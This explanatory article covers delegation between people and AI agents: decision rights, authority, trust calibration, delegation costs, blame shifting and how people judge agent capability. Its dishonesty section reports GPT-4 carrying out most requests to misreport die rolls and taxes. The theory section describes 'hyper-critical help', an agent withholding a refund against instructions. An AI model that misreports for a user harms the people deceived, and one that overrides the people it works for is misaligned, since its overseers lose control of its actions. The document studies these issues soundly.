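# Delegating tasks and decisions between people and AI agents: judging ability, handling failure and restoring trust

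## What is handed over when a task is delegated

Delegation means giving another party a task together with some right to decide how to do it. Managers delegate to staff, shareholders to directors, and clients to lawyers. People now also delegate to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with tools such as databases and payment systems, rather than only answering questions as a plain chatbot does. The party that hands over the task is the delegator, and the party that receives it is the delegate. Either can be a person or an AI agent. Economists call the delegator and delegate the principal and agent, which gets confusing when "agent" can also mean software.

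Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator not only divides up work but also assigns authority and responsibility, and so has to weigh the risk that the delegate will do the job badly. A program that passes a calculation to one of its own subroutines divides the work but does little to assign authority or responsibility, or to weigh that risk.

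### Work, decision rights, responsibility and accountability

Delegating a task can transfer four things: the work itself, the decision right, responsibility and accountability. A decision right is the recognised power to make a certain choice without asking anyone else. Responsibility is the duty to see the task through, and accountability means having to answer for the outcome.

At a hypothetical firm's refund desk, an AI agent reads each claim, looks up the order and writes a recommendation, which the desk's supervisor accepts or rejects. The supervisor has delegated the work but kept the decision right. If the supervisor later lets the agent pay refunds by itself, the agent also takes on the decision right and the duty to get through the queue. If the agent then pays a fraudulent claim, the finance director will still want an explanation from the supervisor, who neither worked on that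 claim nor decided it. An agent can also delegate work to a person while keeping the decision, for example by sending a clerk a photograph of a broken kettle and asking whether the damage looks real.

Decision rights can be divided by action and can expire. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research done jointly by people and AI systems, treats permission to propose something as separate from permission to execute it, approve it, stop it or escalate it (pass the decision up to someone else). In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Her ownership of the agent, which makes her accountable for it, has no such end date.

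Ordinary users seem to like these intermediate settings. In *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 272 participants evaluated 23 everyday scenarios and chose partial delegation most often. They were judging descriptions, though, and people may choose differently with their own money at stake.

Writers disagree about whether delegation transfers accountability. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero list it among the things transferred. Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, observe that an AI system may take on responsibility for executing a task while a human usually remains accountable for it. In *The Start Button Problem* (2025), delegation similarly passes on power over the task and responsibility for carrying it out, but on the principal-agent view the paper discusses, the principal is still responsible for what the AI agent does. Part of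 the disagreement goes away because delegation can make another party accountable without releasing the first. A human clerk answers to the supervisor, who answers to the director. An AI agent has no wages or career to lose, so demanding that it answer for a loss achieves little, and a person is expected to answer instead.

### Another's action inside one's own plan

An older theory, from research on software agents, explains why delegators keep an interest in a task after handing it over. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) sought a foundation for the idea that an agent acts "on behalf of" somebody, which they thought autonomy and cooperation also needed. As Falcone and Castelfranchi restate the theory in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, A delegates to B when A needs or wants an action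 of B's and includes it in A's own plan. For example, the supervisor plans to clear the queue by Friday. The agent's handling of claims is a step in that plan, and if the step fails, the plan may fail too.

Delegation in this sense does not require a request. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, A wants a result, believes that B can and will produce it in time, prefers to get it that way, and therefore does not produce it alone. For example, if the warehouse inspects every returned parcel anyway, the supervisor can drop inspection from the desk's routine without telling the warehouse staff. Strict delegation rests on an agreement in which B knows that A is counting on B, accepts the task, and commits to A to do it.

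The weak form is easier to apply to AI agents because it can exist entirely in the delegator's mind, so nobody has to settle whether the software intends anything. The strict form requires acceptance, which *The Start Button Problem* uses to distinguish delegation from mere activation, such as pressing the button that starts a factory. It is unclear whether an AI agent's typed promise to take care of something counts as acceptance.

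In this theory, A delegates both an action and the result it should bring about. A can specify both completely, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, or leave part of them open, as in "settle this customer's complaint". A may do this for convenience, but often A does not know enough about the situation to specify the steps, and B, who is closer to it, does. The decisions left to B are B's discretion. Some discretion always remains, because B must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. If B also sees only its own part of the plan, A and B can end up carrying out a plan that neither of them knows in full.

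Checking the result is a separate action from doing the task. The delegator can check it, ask a third party to do so, leave the checking to the delegate, or have nobody check. Any of these arrangements can remain unstated. For example, a supervisor who has never said who checks the refunds may be assuming that someone in accounts does.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also rank what B may do with the task once B has it. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent to refund a customer's card:

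- Literal help is refunding the card.
- Overhelp is refunding the card and also cancelling the customer's repeat order for the same faulty product.
- Critical help is finding the card closed and paying the money into the customer's bank account, which reaches the intended result by another route.
- Hyper-critical help is withholding the refund because the claim looks fraudulent. The agent then serves an interest that the supervisor had not considered, and does not do what the supervisor asked.

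A delegate that goes beyond literal help may do exactly what the delegator would have wanted, or may commit a serious breach. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this risk as a consequence of using a capable delegate, because the better it can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the more likely it is to do something the delegator didn't expect. They deliberately exclude delegates with their own goals, so the conflicts they describe arise even when the delegate is trying to help.

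### Appraisal, distribution and coordination

The plan-based theory describes what the two parties have in mind when a task is handed over. In 2021, the information systems researchers Baird and Maruping proposed a framework that follows the relationship over time. They define delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to ...". *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition.

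Svensson and Keller set out the parts of the framework. Each party, human or machine, has endowments (its assets and capabilities), preferences, and a role as delegator or as "proxy", which is Baird and Maruping's word for the delegate. Three mechanisms connect the two parties:

- Appraisal is one party's judgement of what the other can do, often by comparison with itself. It may be reasoned or emotional, and it changes with experience.
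- Distribution is the actual passing of rights and responsibilities, either by straight transfer or through negotiation, with rules and constraints attached.
- Coordination is what follows the handover: monitoring progress and revising the rules. It costs the delegator time and attention.

Attributes of the task, such as its complexity, affect all three mechanisms. The work ends in success, partial progress or failure, and the outcome informs the next appraisal. At the refund desk, the supervisor appraises the agent on a trial batch, assigns it a class of claims with a spending limit, reads a weekly sample, and raises or lowers the limit based on what the sample contains.

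Svensson and Keller applied the framework to interviews with 17 second-year students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming coursework. The students almost always appraised the software and transferred rights to it, rather than the reverse. They also did most of the coordinating, though the software occasionally asked for clarification. The study is small, and the interviewer also taught part of the course. The researchers sorted the interviews only into the framework's existing categories, so they were unlikely to find anything it lacks. The study also describes the chat assistants of its time more than agents that act on their own.

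The framework allows a person to delegate to an AI agent and an AI agent to delegate to a person. Guggenberger and colleagues give an example of an AI system delegating to a person in breast cancer screening, where the system handles the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and refers the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Tomašev and colleagues mention ride-hailing and logistics, where software allocates tasks to workers and measures their performance, and they cite research linking such systems to stress and health risks. Guggenberger and colleagues also count unclear accountability for the result among the uncertainties that arise when an AI agent delegates to a person.

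An AI agent may also delegate to another AI agent, in a chain that begins or ends with a person. For example, a supervisor may instruct one agent, which instructs another, which writes to a customer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misreading of the original intention can pass down such a chain if each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't break a hard rule.

### Formal and real authority

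Transferring the right to make a decision does not necessarily transfer control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's affairs but limited control over the board, which the top executives may dominate. Those executives, in turn, often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to information.

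Their model has a delegator and a delegate choosing among projects that at first all look alike. Some of the projects would be very bad. The delegator learns what each is worth with probability *E*, and the delegate does so with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The project that the delegate likes best is worth, on average, only a fraction *α* of that. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

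*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of informing herself.

The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose. The second covers those in which only the delegate does. She then approves whatever he proposes, and is right to, because his favourite option is worth something to her, while a blind choice of her own could be a disaster. If neither knows anything, nothing happens.

Handing over the formal right to decide may change little if the delegator rarely knows enough to overrule the delegate, because she has already given up most of her control. Suppose the delegator is informed 10% of the time and the delegate 90%. She decides in 10% of cases, his proposal goes through in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and nobody acts in the remaining 9%. If she gives him the formal right to decide, and both put in the same effort as before, his share rises from 81% to 90%. If she were informed half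 the time, the same transfer would double his share, from 45% to 90%.

Overload produces this situation even when nobody intends it. A delegator with too many matters to decide has little time to learn about each, so she ends up approving projects that she would otherwise have rejected. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole do see a benefit in giving up control, because a delegate who knows that nobody will overrule him has more reason to gather information. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that a delegator may therefore get a better-informed delegate by staying ignorant herself, since her ignorance makes her promise not to interfere believable.

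This argument about effort fits human delegates better than software, because software will study the information it is given without being promised discretion over the decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider a principal who can give a decision to a human or to an AI whose choices match her wishes more closely. When she wants the human to put effort into learning about the options, she becomes more likely to give the human the authority, and even to invest less in the AI's reliability.

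The argument about information also holds for AI agents. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to software that advises managers: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. A supervisor who sees only two of five possible settlements cannot choose the other three, even if the system had no motive for leaving them out.

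A person who approves what they cannot assess has only formal authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* gives a usable test for substantive approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice. If the refund supervisor sees only a two-line summary and an "approve" button, and cannot look up the order history, the approval is little more than a formality. The supervisor may also take the blame for payments they had no meaningful control over.

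### Trust, reliance and calibration

Delegators who cannot inspect everything have to trust the delegate to some extent. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that another party will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In delegation, trust is the delegator's belief that the delegate will do the task as intended. Reliance is what the delegator then does, such as handing over the task or skipping a check.

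Earlier writers often conflated trust with reliance, some defining trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and others as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because trust is only one of the reasons people rely on a machine. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A refund supervisor with a long queue may approve everything unread while trusting the agent very little, so it would be a mistake to infer trust from those approvals.

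Lee and See group the evidence for trust under performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers made it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a delegator who knows only that an agent has always succeeded has no other reason to trust it once it fails.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. The word also describes stated or felt confidence. Someone who is 80% sure about each of many claims is well calibrated if about 80% of those judgements turn out to be right. Trusting automation beyond its abilities leads to over-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours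 before it ran aground. Trusting automation too little leads to under-reliance, or disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse is easier to notice because it can cause accidents, while disuse mostly makes work take longer than it needs to.

A single level of trust can be wrong for particular tasks even when it is right on average. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions, situations or moments. The refund agent might be excellent with claims for missing parcels, which can be settled from the courier's records, and poor with claims for damaged goods, which require interpreting a photograph. A supervisor who trusted the agent moderately on both would check too many of the missing-parcel claims and too few of the damaged-goods claims.

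## Choosing which tasks and decisions to delegate

Some tasks are much safer to delegate than others. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven characteristics of a task to consider when deciding whether to delegate it. Five describe the work itself: its complexity, uncertainty, duration, running cost, and the tools, data permissions or human skills it requires. Constraints are the legal, ethical and operational limits on how anyone may do the task. Contextuality is how much background the delegate needs and how sensitive that background is. A refund agent that can read a customer's whole order history will probably judge claims better than one that sees only the claim form, but it also puts more private data at risk. The other four characteristics, criticality, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity, most affect how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it.

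### Criticality, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity

Criticality is how much a task matters and how bad the consequences of failure would be. An easy task can still be critical. For example, copying a customer's account number into a payment form is simple, but one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so a delegator can accept one from a delegate they do not trust at all. Open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or a lot of work to check the results. At the refund desk, anyone can look up whether the courier recorded a delivery, but there may be no way to tell whether a kettle was already broken when the customer opened the box.

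Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until every piece can be verified that way. For example, the delegator might split "Settle this customer's complaint" into finding the order, confirming the delivery date, calculating the refund due and drafting a reply. The rule works well for software, where automated tests can check each piece, but less well for tasks that require judgement, because four correct pieces can still produce an unfair settlement, and some questions stay just as hard to check however finely the delegator divides them.

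Reversibility is how far anyone can undo a task's effects. A draft email or a flag on a database entry is easy to undo, but a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database is much harder to undo. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter controls on authority and liability for tasks that are hard to reverse. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time, so skipping a check can make a reversible action irreversible. A firm may be able to cancel a mistaken card refund the same afternoon, for example, but not three months later.

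Subjectivity is the extent to which a task's success depends on preference instead of fact. Someone who asks for "a compelling logo" usually cannot say in advance what would count as one, and has to react to several drafts. Delegating such a task saves the delegator less time than it seems to, because they have to keep supplying the standard for judging the work.

Tomašev and colleagues say that the best choice balances cost, speed, quality, privacy and risk, and that the right balance depends on the delegator's circumstances, but they don't weight these factors. Their advice is sound but too general to help a supervisor decide whether to give the refund queue to an agent. For routine work with known prices, a calculation is more useful.

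### What it costs to delegate a refund request

Suppose a clerk at the refund desk spends $3 worth of time on each request and gets 2% of them wrong, and that each wrong decision costs the firm $50. A request handled by hand then costs, on average,

$3 + 0.02 × $50 = $4.00.

The AI agent costs $0.20 per request and gets 90% of them right, a rate the supervisor would have to estimate from trials or past work. A person reviews every decision for $0.50 and catches 80% of the agent's failures. A clerk redoes those by hand at the usual $4.00, and the agent gets no second attempt, which would bring costs of its own. The other 20% of the failures go through and cost $50 each. The average cost is now

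$0.20 + $0.50 + 0.10 × (0.80 × $4.00 + 0.20 × $50) = $2.02.

Without the review, every failure goes through, and each request costs an average of $0.20 + 0.10 × $50 = $5.20. Delegating then loses $1.20 per request, whereas with the fifty-cent review it saves $1.98.

The agent could be much less reliable than this and still be worth using. Each failure adds an average of $13.20 to the cost of reviewed work (the bracket in the sum above), so at a 25% failure rate the total is $0.70 + 0.25 × $13.20 = $4.00, the same as doing the work by hand. Delegation with review therefore saves money if the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time. If an error costs $500 instead of $50, the required success rate rises to about 89%.

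| | Error costs $50 | Error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4.00 | $13.00 |
| Agent with review | $2.02 | $11.74 |
| Agent without review | $5.20 | $50.20 |
| Success rate above which delegation with review pays | 75% | about 89% |

The success rate the agent needs doesn't rise further, because the clerk's own mistakes become more expensive too. But delegation makes this desk slightly less accurate. The reviewer misses failures on 2% of all requests, and the clerk gets a few of the redone ones wrong, so 2.16% of requests end in an error, compared with 2% by hand. Delegation saves only labour, and once an error costs more than about $1,290, the extra errors cost more than the labour saved. An agent with a 90% success rate is then no longer worth using, even with review.

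The sum assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct decision. If the reviewer wrongly sent back one correct decision in ten, clerks would redo another 9% of requests and the average cost would rise to $2.38. The sum also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that the requests the agent gets wrong are no harder than average for the reviewer or the clerk. This is optimistic, because a forged receipt that fools the agent may also fool a person. If the reviewer caught only half of the agent's failures, the average cost would be $3.40.

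The 90% is also an average over different kinds of claims. Suppose three-quarters of the claims are for missing parcels and the rest are for damaged goods. If the agent is right on 96% of the missing-parcel claims and 72% of the damaged-goods claims, its overall rate is still 90%, but it falls below the 75% bar on damaged goods. If the supervisor gives it only the missing-parcel claims, the average cost across the desk falls from $2.02 to $1.92.

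Small tasks can take more work to delegate than to do. Tomašev and colleagues call the threshold below which this happens a "complexity floor". Delegating means choosing who gets the task, agreeing the terms, writing the specification and checking the result, and this overhead can exceed the value of a short, predictable task of little importance. The refund desk's saving depends on the agent already knowing the routine. If the supervisor has to spend $2 worth of time explaining one unusual request, the clerk might as well handle it.

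Overhead can also rule out delegating very important tasks to AI. Tomašev and colleagues think that when failure would have serious consequences, rigorous monitoring may make an AI agent more expensive than a human delegate. An AI agent deciding whether to delegate has to make similar comparisons. It can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, go to an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. These options differ in cost and in how confident the agent can be in them.

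### Wanting to keep the decision

People may refuse to give up a decision even when delegating it would leave them better off. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this reluctance in a laboratory experiment with human delegates. A participant acting as the principal could choose a project and put effort into it, or let another participant do both. Effort was costly but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the other participant in order to delegate. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to her.

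Delegating and keeping control each amounted to a lottery over payments to the two people. Later in the experiment, participants put a cash value on the same lotteries with no decision right attached. If they had cared only about the money, they should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery about 17% more, so they had been demanding that much extra before they would let somebody else decide. Attitudes to risk do not explain the gap, because participants priced both lotteries with the risks included.

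A premium of this size would not stop the refund supervisor from delegating, because the agent roughly halves the cost of a request, but it could if the costs were closer. Whether keeping the decision would then be a mistake depends on who pays. A person who likes planning her own holiday can reasonably spend a bit more to do so, but a supervisor who keeps refund decisions because she enjoys making them is spending the firm's money. We cannot tell from the experiment whether people would demand more or less for giving a decision to an AI agent.

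### Shifting the blame

Delegators can also have bad reasons to delegate, such as avoiding blame. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office answered that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether delegators can avoid blame this way.

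In one experiment, 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine whether another participant received a bonus. The delegate was a person for about half of them and, for the rest, a program that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and set the amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome.

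When the bonus was lost, evaluators gave more to choosers who had delegated to the program (€1.30 on average) than to those who had relied on their own work (€0.85). In the group with human delegates, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the reward in either group.

Feier and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that delegators can shift blame to a machine but not to a person. The difference in the machine group is barely significant (p = 0.041) and is one of four such comparisons. Finding a significant difference in one group but not in the other also doesn't show that the two groups differ. The more direct comparison is between the rewards for delegating to the program (€1.30) and to a person (€0.83), but individual rewards varied so widely that chance could easily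 produce that gap.

Of the participants offered the program, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a person. The difference was not significant, so participants did not clearly take advantage of the milder treatment either. People delegated more when they thought they had made more mistakes themselves and when they disliked risk.

Other researchers expect people to be blamed more when machines are involved. M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident they could not control. Both effects could occur in the same firm. The director who bought the refund agent might escape criticism for a bad payment while the clerk who clicked "approve" is blamed for it.

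### Loosening honesty

The way a delegator gives instructions can also make dishonesty easier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report ten die rolls, at one cent per point. The true rolls added up to 35 cents, and anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it for them. The share who were honest depended heavily on the method:

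- Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.
- Of those who wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3", about 75% were honest.
- Of those who trained the program by picking one of three sets of example reports, about 50% picked the honest set.
- Of those who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

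These rates come from an experiment with 597 people who had no choice about delegating. They were nearly the same in a second experiment with 801 people, in which about half of those who could delegate did so. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people avoid cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes the lie explicit, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the program should misreport the roll.

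The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14% would have appeared honest. But random choice cannot explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of the participants who used the dial cheated as much as they could. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far people inflated the rolls instead of whether they were honest.

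The refund supervisor has a similar choice of instructions. The supervisor can be asked to defend a specific rule, such as "Reject claims made more than 60 days after delivery", but a broad goal such as "Keep refund spending down" lets the supervisor benefit from wrongful refusals without having ordered any. The cost calculation would not reveal this problem if the firm counted only its own losses, because a valid claim that a customer gave up on would count as a saving.

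People now mostly instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the evidence of dishonesty among delegators is weaker there. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine delegate. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, but the researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

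GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests for full cheating in the die task and 61% in the tax task. Human delegates carried out 42% and 26%, although they earned a bonus for following instructions. An explicit ban on the specific misreporting, added at the end of the user's message, reduced compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. The newest models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old, so their rates may be a poor guide to current agents. The results for rules, examples and dials are less likely to become outdated, because they depend on how people behave.

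After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would prefer to do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or making it the default.

### What people say they want to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one at random from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Respondents also rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, their privacy concerns, the savings they expected, and whether life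 would be less fulfilling if AI did the task.

Respondents wanted AI to do the most in travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least in mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". The other six areas averaged between 1.93 and 2.26. These averages don't show some of the disagreement within areas. For example, personal finance had the third-highest share of people who wanted AI to do everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (19%). Over all areas, 15% of answers were for complete delegation and 16% for none, so most people wanted something in between, as Mihale-Wilson's participants had.

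Trust had the strongest association with these preferences. With the other factors held constant, people who rated their trust in the agent one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation. A one-point difference in expected savings was associated with only 0.07 points more. Fear of a less fulfilling life was associated with slightly less automation, which fits the idea that some people value doing a task for its own sake. These are associations between answers people gave in one sitting, and already wanting to delegate a task may have led people to rate the agent as more trustworthy.

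Wheeler and colleagues detected no association between privacy worries and automation after adjusting for trust and the other factors, but privacy may still matter to people. If privacy worries make people trust an agent less, and lower trust makes them less willing to delegate, an analysis that holds trust constant will hide the effect.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation to describe how the AI should do the task. They interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for approval, review or similar control, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action for them and 66% asked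 for help or collaboration, with some answers counting as both. People may have left out approval because they took it for granted or because they didn't want to be bothered with it, and answers to an open question can't show which.

The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 62% reported a positive attitude to it. They were judging imagined agents, so they had no experience of those agents making mistakes such as losing their money or booking the wrong flight.

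## How people judge what an agent can do

The refund desk's sums depend on the agent's 90% success rate on that desk's claims, which nobody can look up. A delegator has to estimate such a rate from impressions, published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), a trial on their own tasks or a record of completed work. Impressions are the weakest evidence and justify little more than a trial. Benchmarks can help a delegator decide which agents are worth trying. A successful trial can justify delegating the kind of task it sampled, and a good record can justify doing so with fewer checks. The delegator can also ask the agent how confident it is, but then has to find out how reliable its answer is.

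### Generalising from one success

People often judge a colleague's ability from a few examples. This usually works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do multivariable calculus, for example, can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. The abilities of AI systems are less even. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that can answer questions on multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who saw it solve the harder problems would reasonably give it the easier ones and get wrong answers.

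To find out how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements. Participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that were likely to prompt a revision. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

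Some of the participants' inferences were sensible but wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track football players swapping positions, participants became more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, which it got wrong. In another case, it worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who would rely on a model if at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca lowest (0.466). For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca). At that threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how confident people were about questions that the model got wrong. People may therefore be less prepared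 for a stronger model's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

The reversal is small, and some of it may be noise, since each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also come from a simulation in which nobody gave a model real work. The models are now several generations old, and people's expectations have probably changed too. But with any model, a supervisor who watches the refund agent settle ten missing-parcel claims learns very little about how it handles photographs of broken kettles.

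### Feeling faster than the clock shows

More experience with an AI tool does not necessarily correct a wrong impression of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

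| | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, even after using it for weeks. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time seem shorter.

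The slowdown itself is a poor guide to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no effect.

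METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

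Self-reported gains are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI, but that the project didn't really need.

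METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Estimates from usage data are high as well. METR (2026) used an AI model to judge how long the work in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, but the researcher who did the analysis calls this a soft upper limit and thinks the real productivity gain is much lower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later investigated Anthropic as a whole and concluded that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because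 AI was doing some of the research. That figure doesn't measure how much time an agent saves on a particular task.

A delegator who wants to know whether an agent saves time therefore has to measure it. The refund supervisor could compare staff hours per hundred claims before and after introducing the agent, including time spent reviewing its decisions and redoing the claims it mishandles.

### What a benchmark score measures

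METR's best-known benchmark figure is the time horizon. METR gives models a set of software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

Most delegators need a higher success rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate goes up. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

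*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply a *k* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model reaches the refund desk's 75% bar only on tasks shorter than about 44 minutes. It reaches the 89% bar, which applies when an error costs $500, only on tasks shorter than about eight minutes.

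Newer models have much longer time horizons, but the estimates are also much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The test contains few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. METR puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

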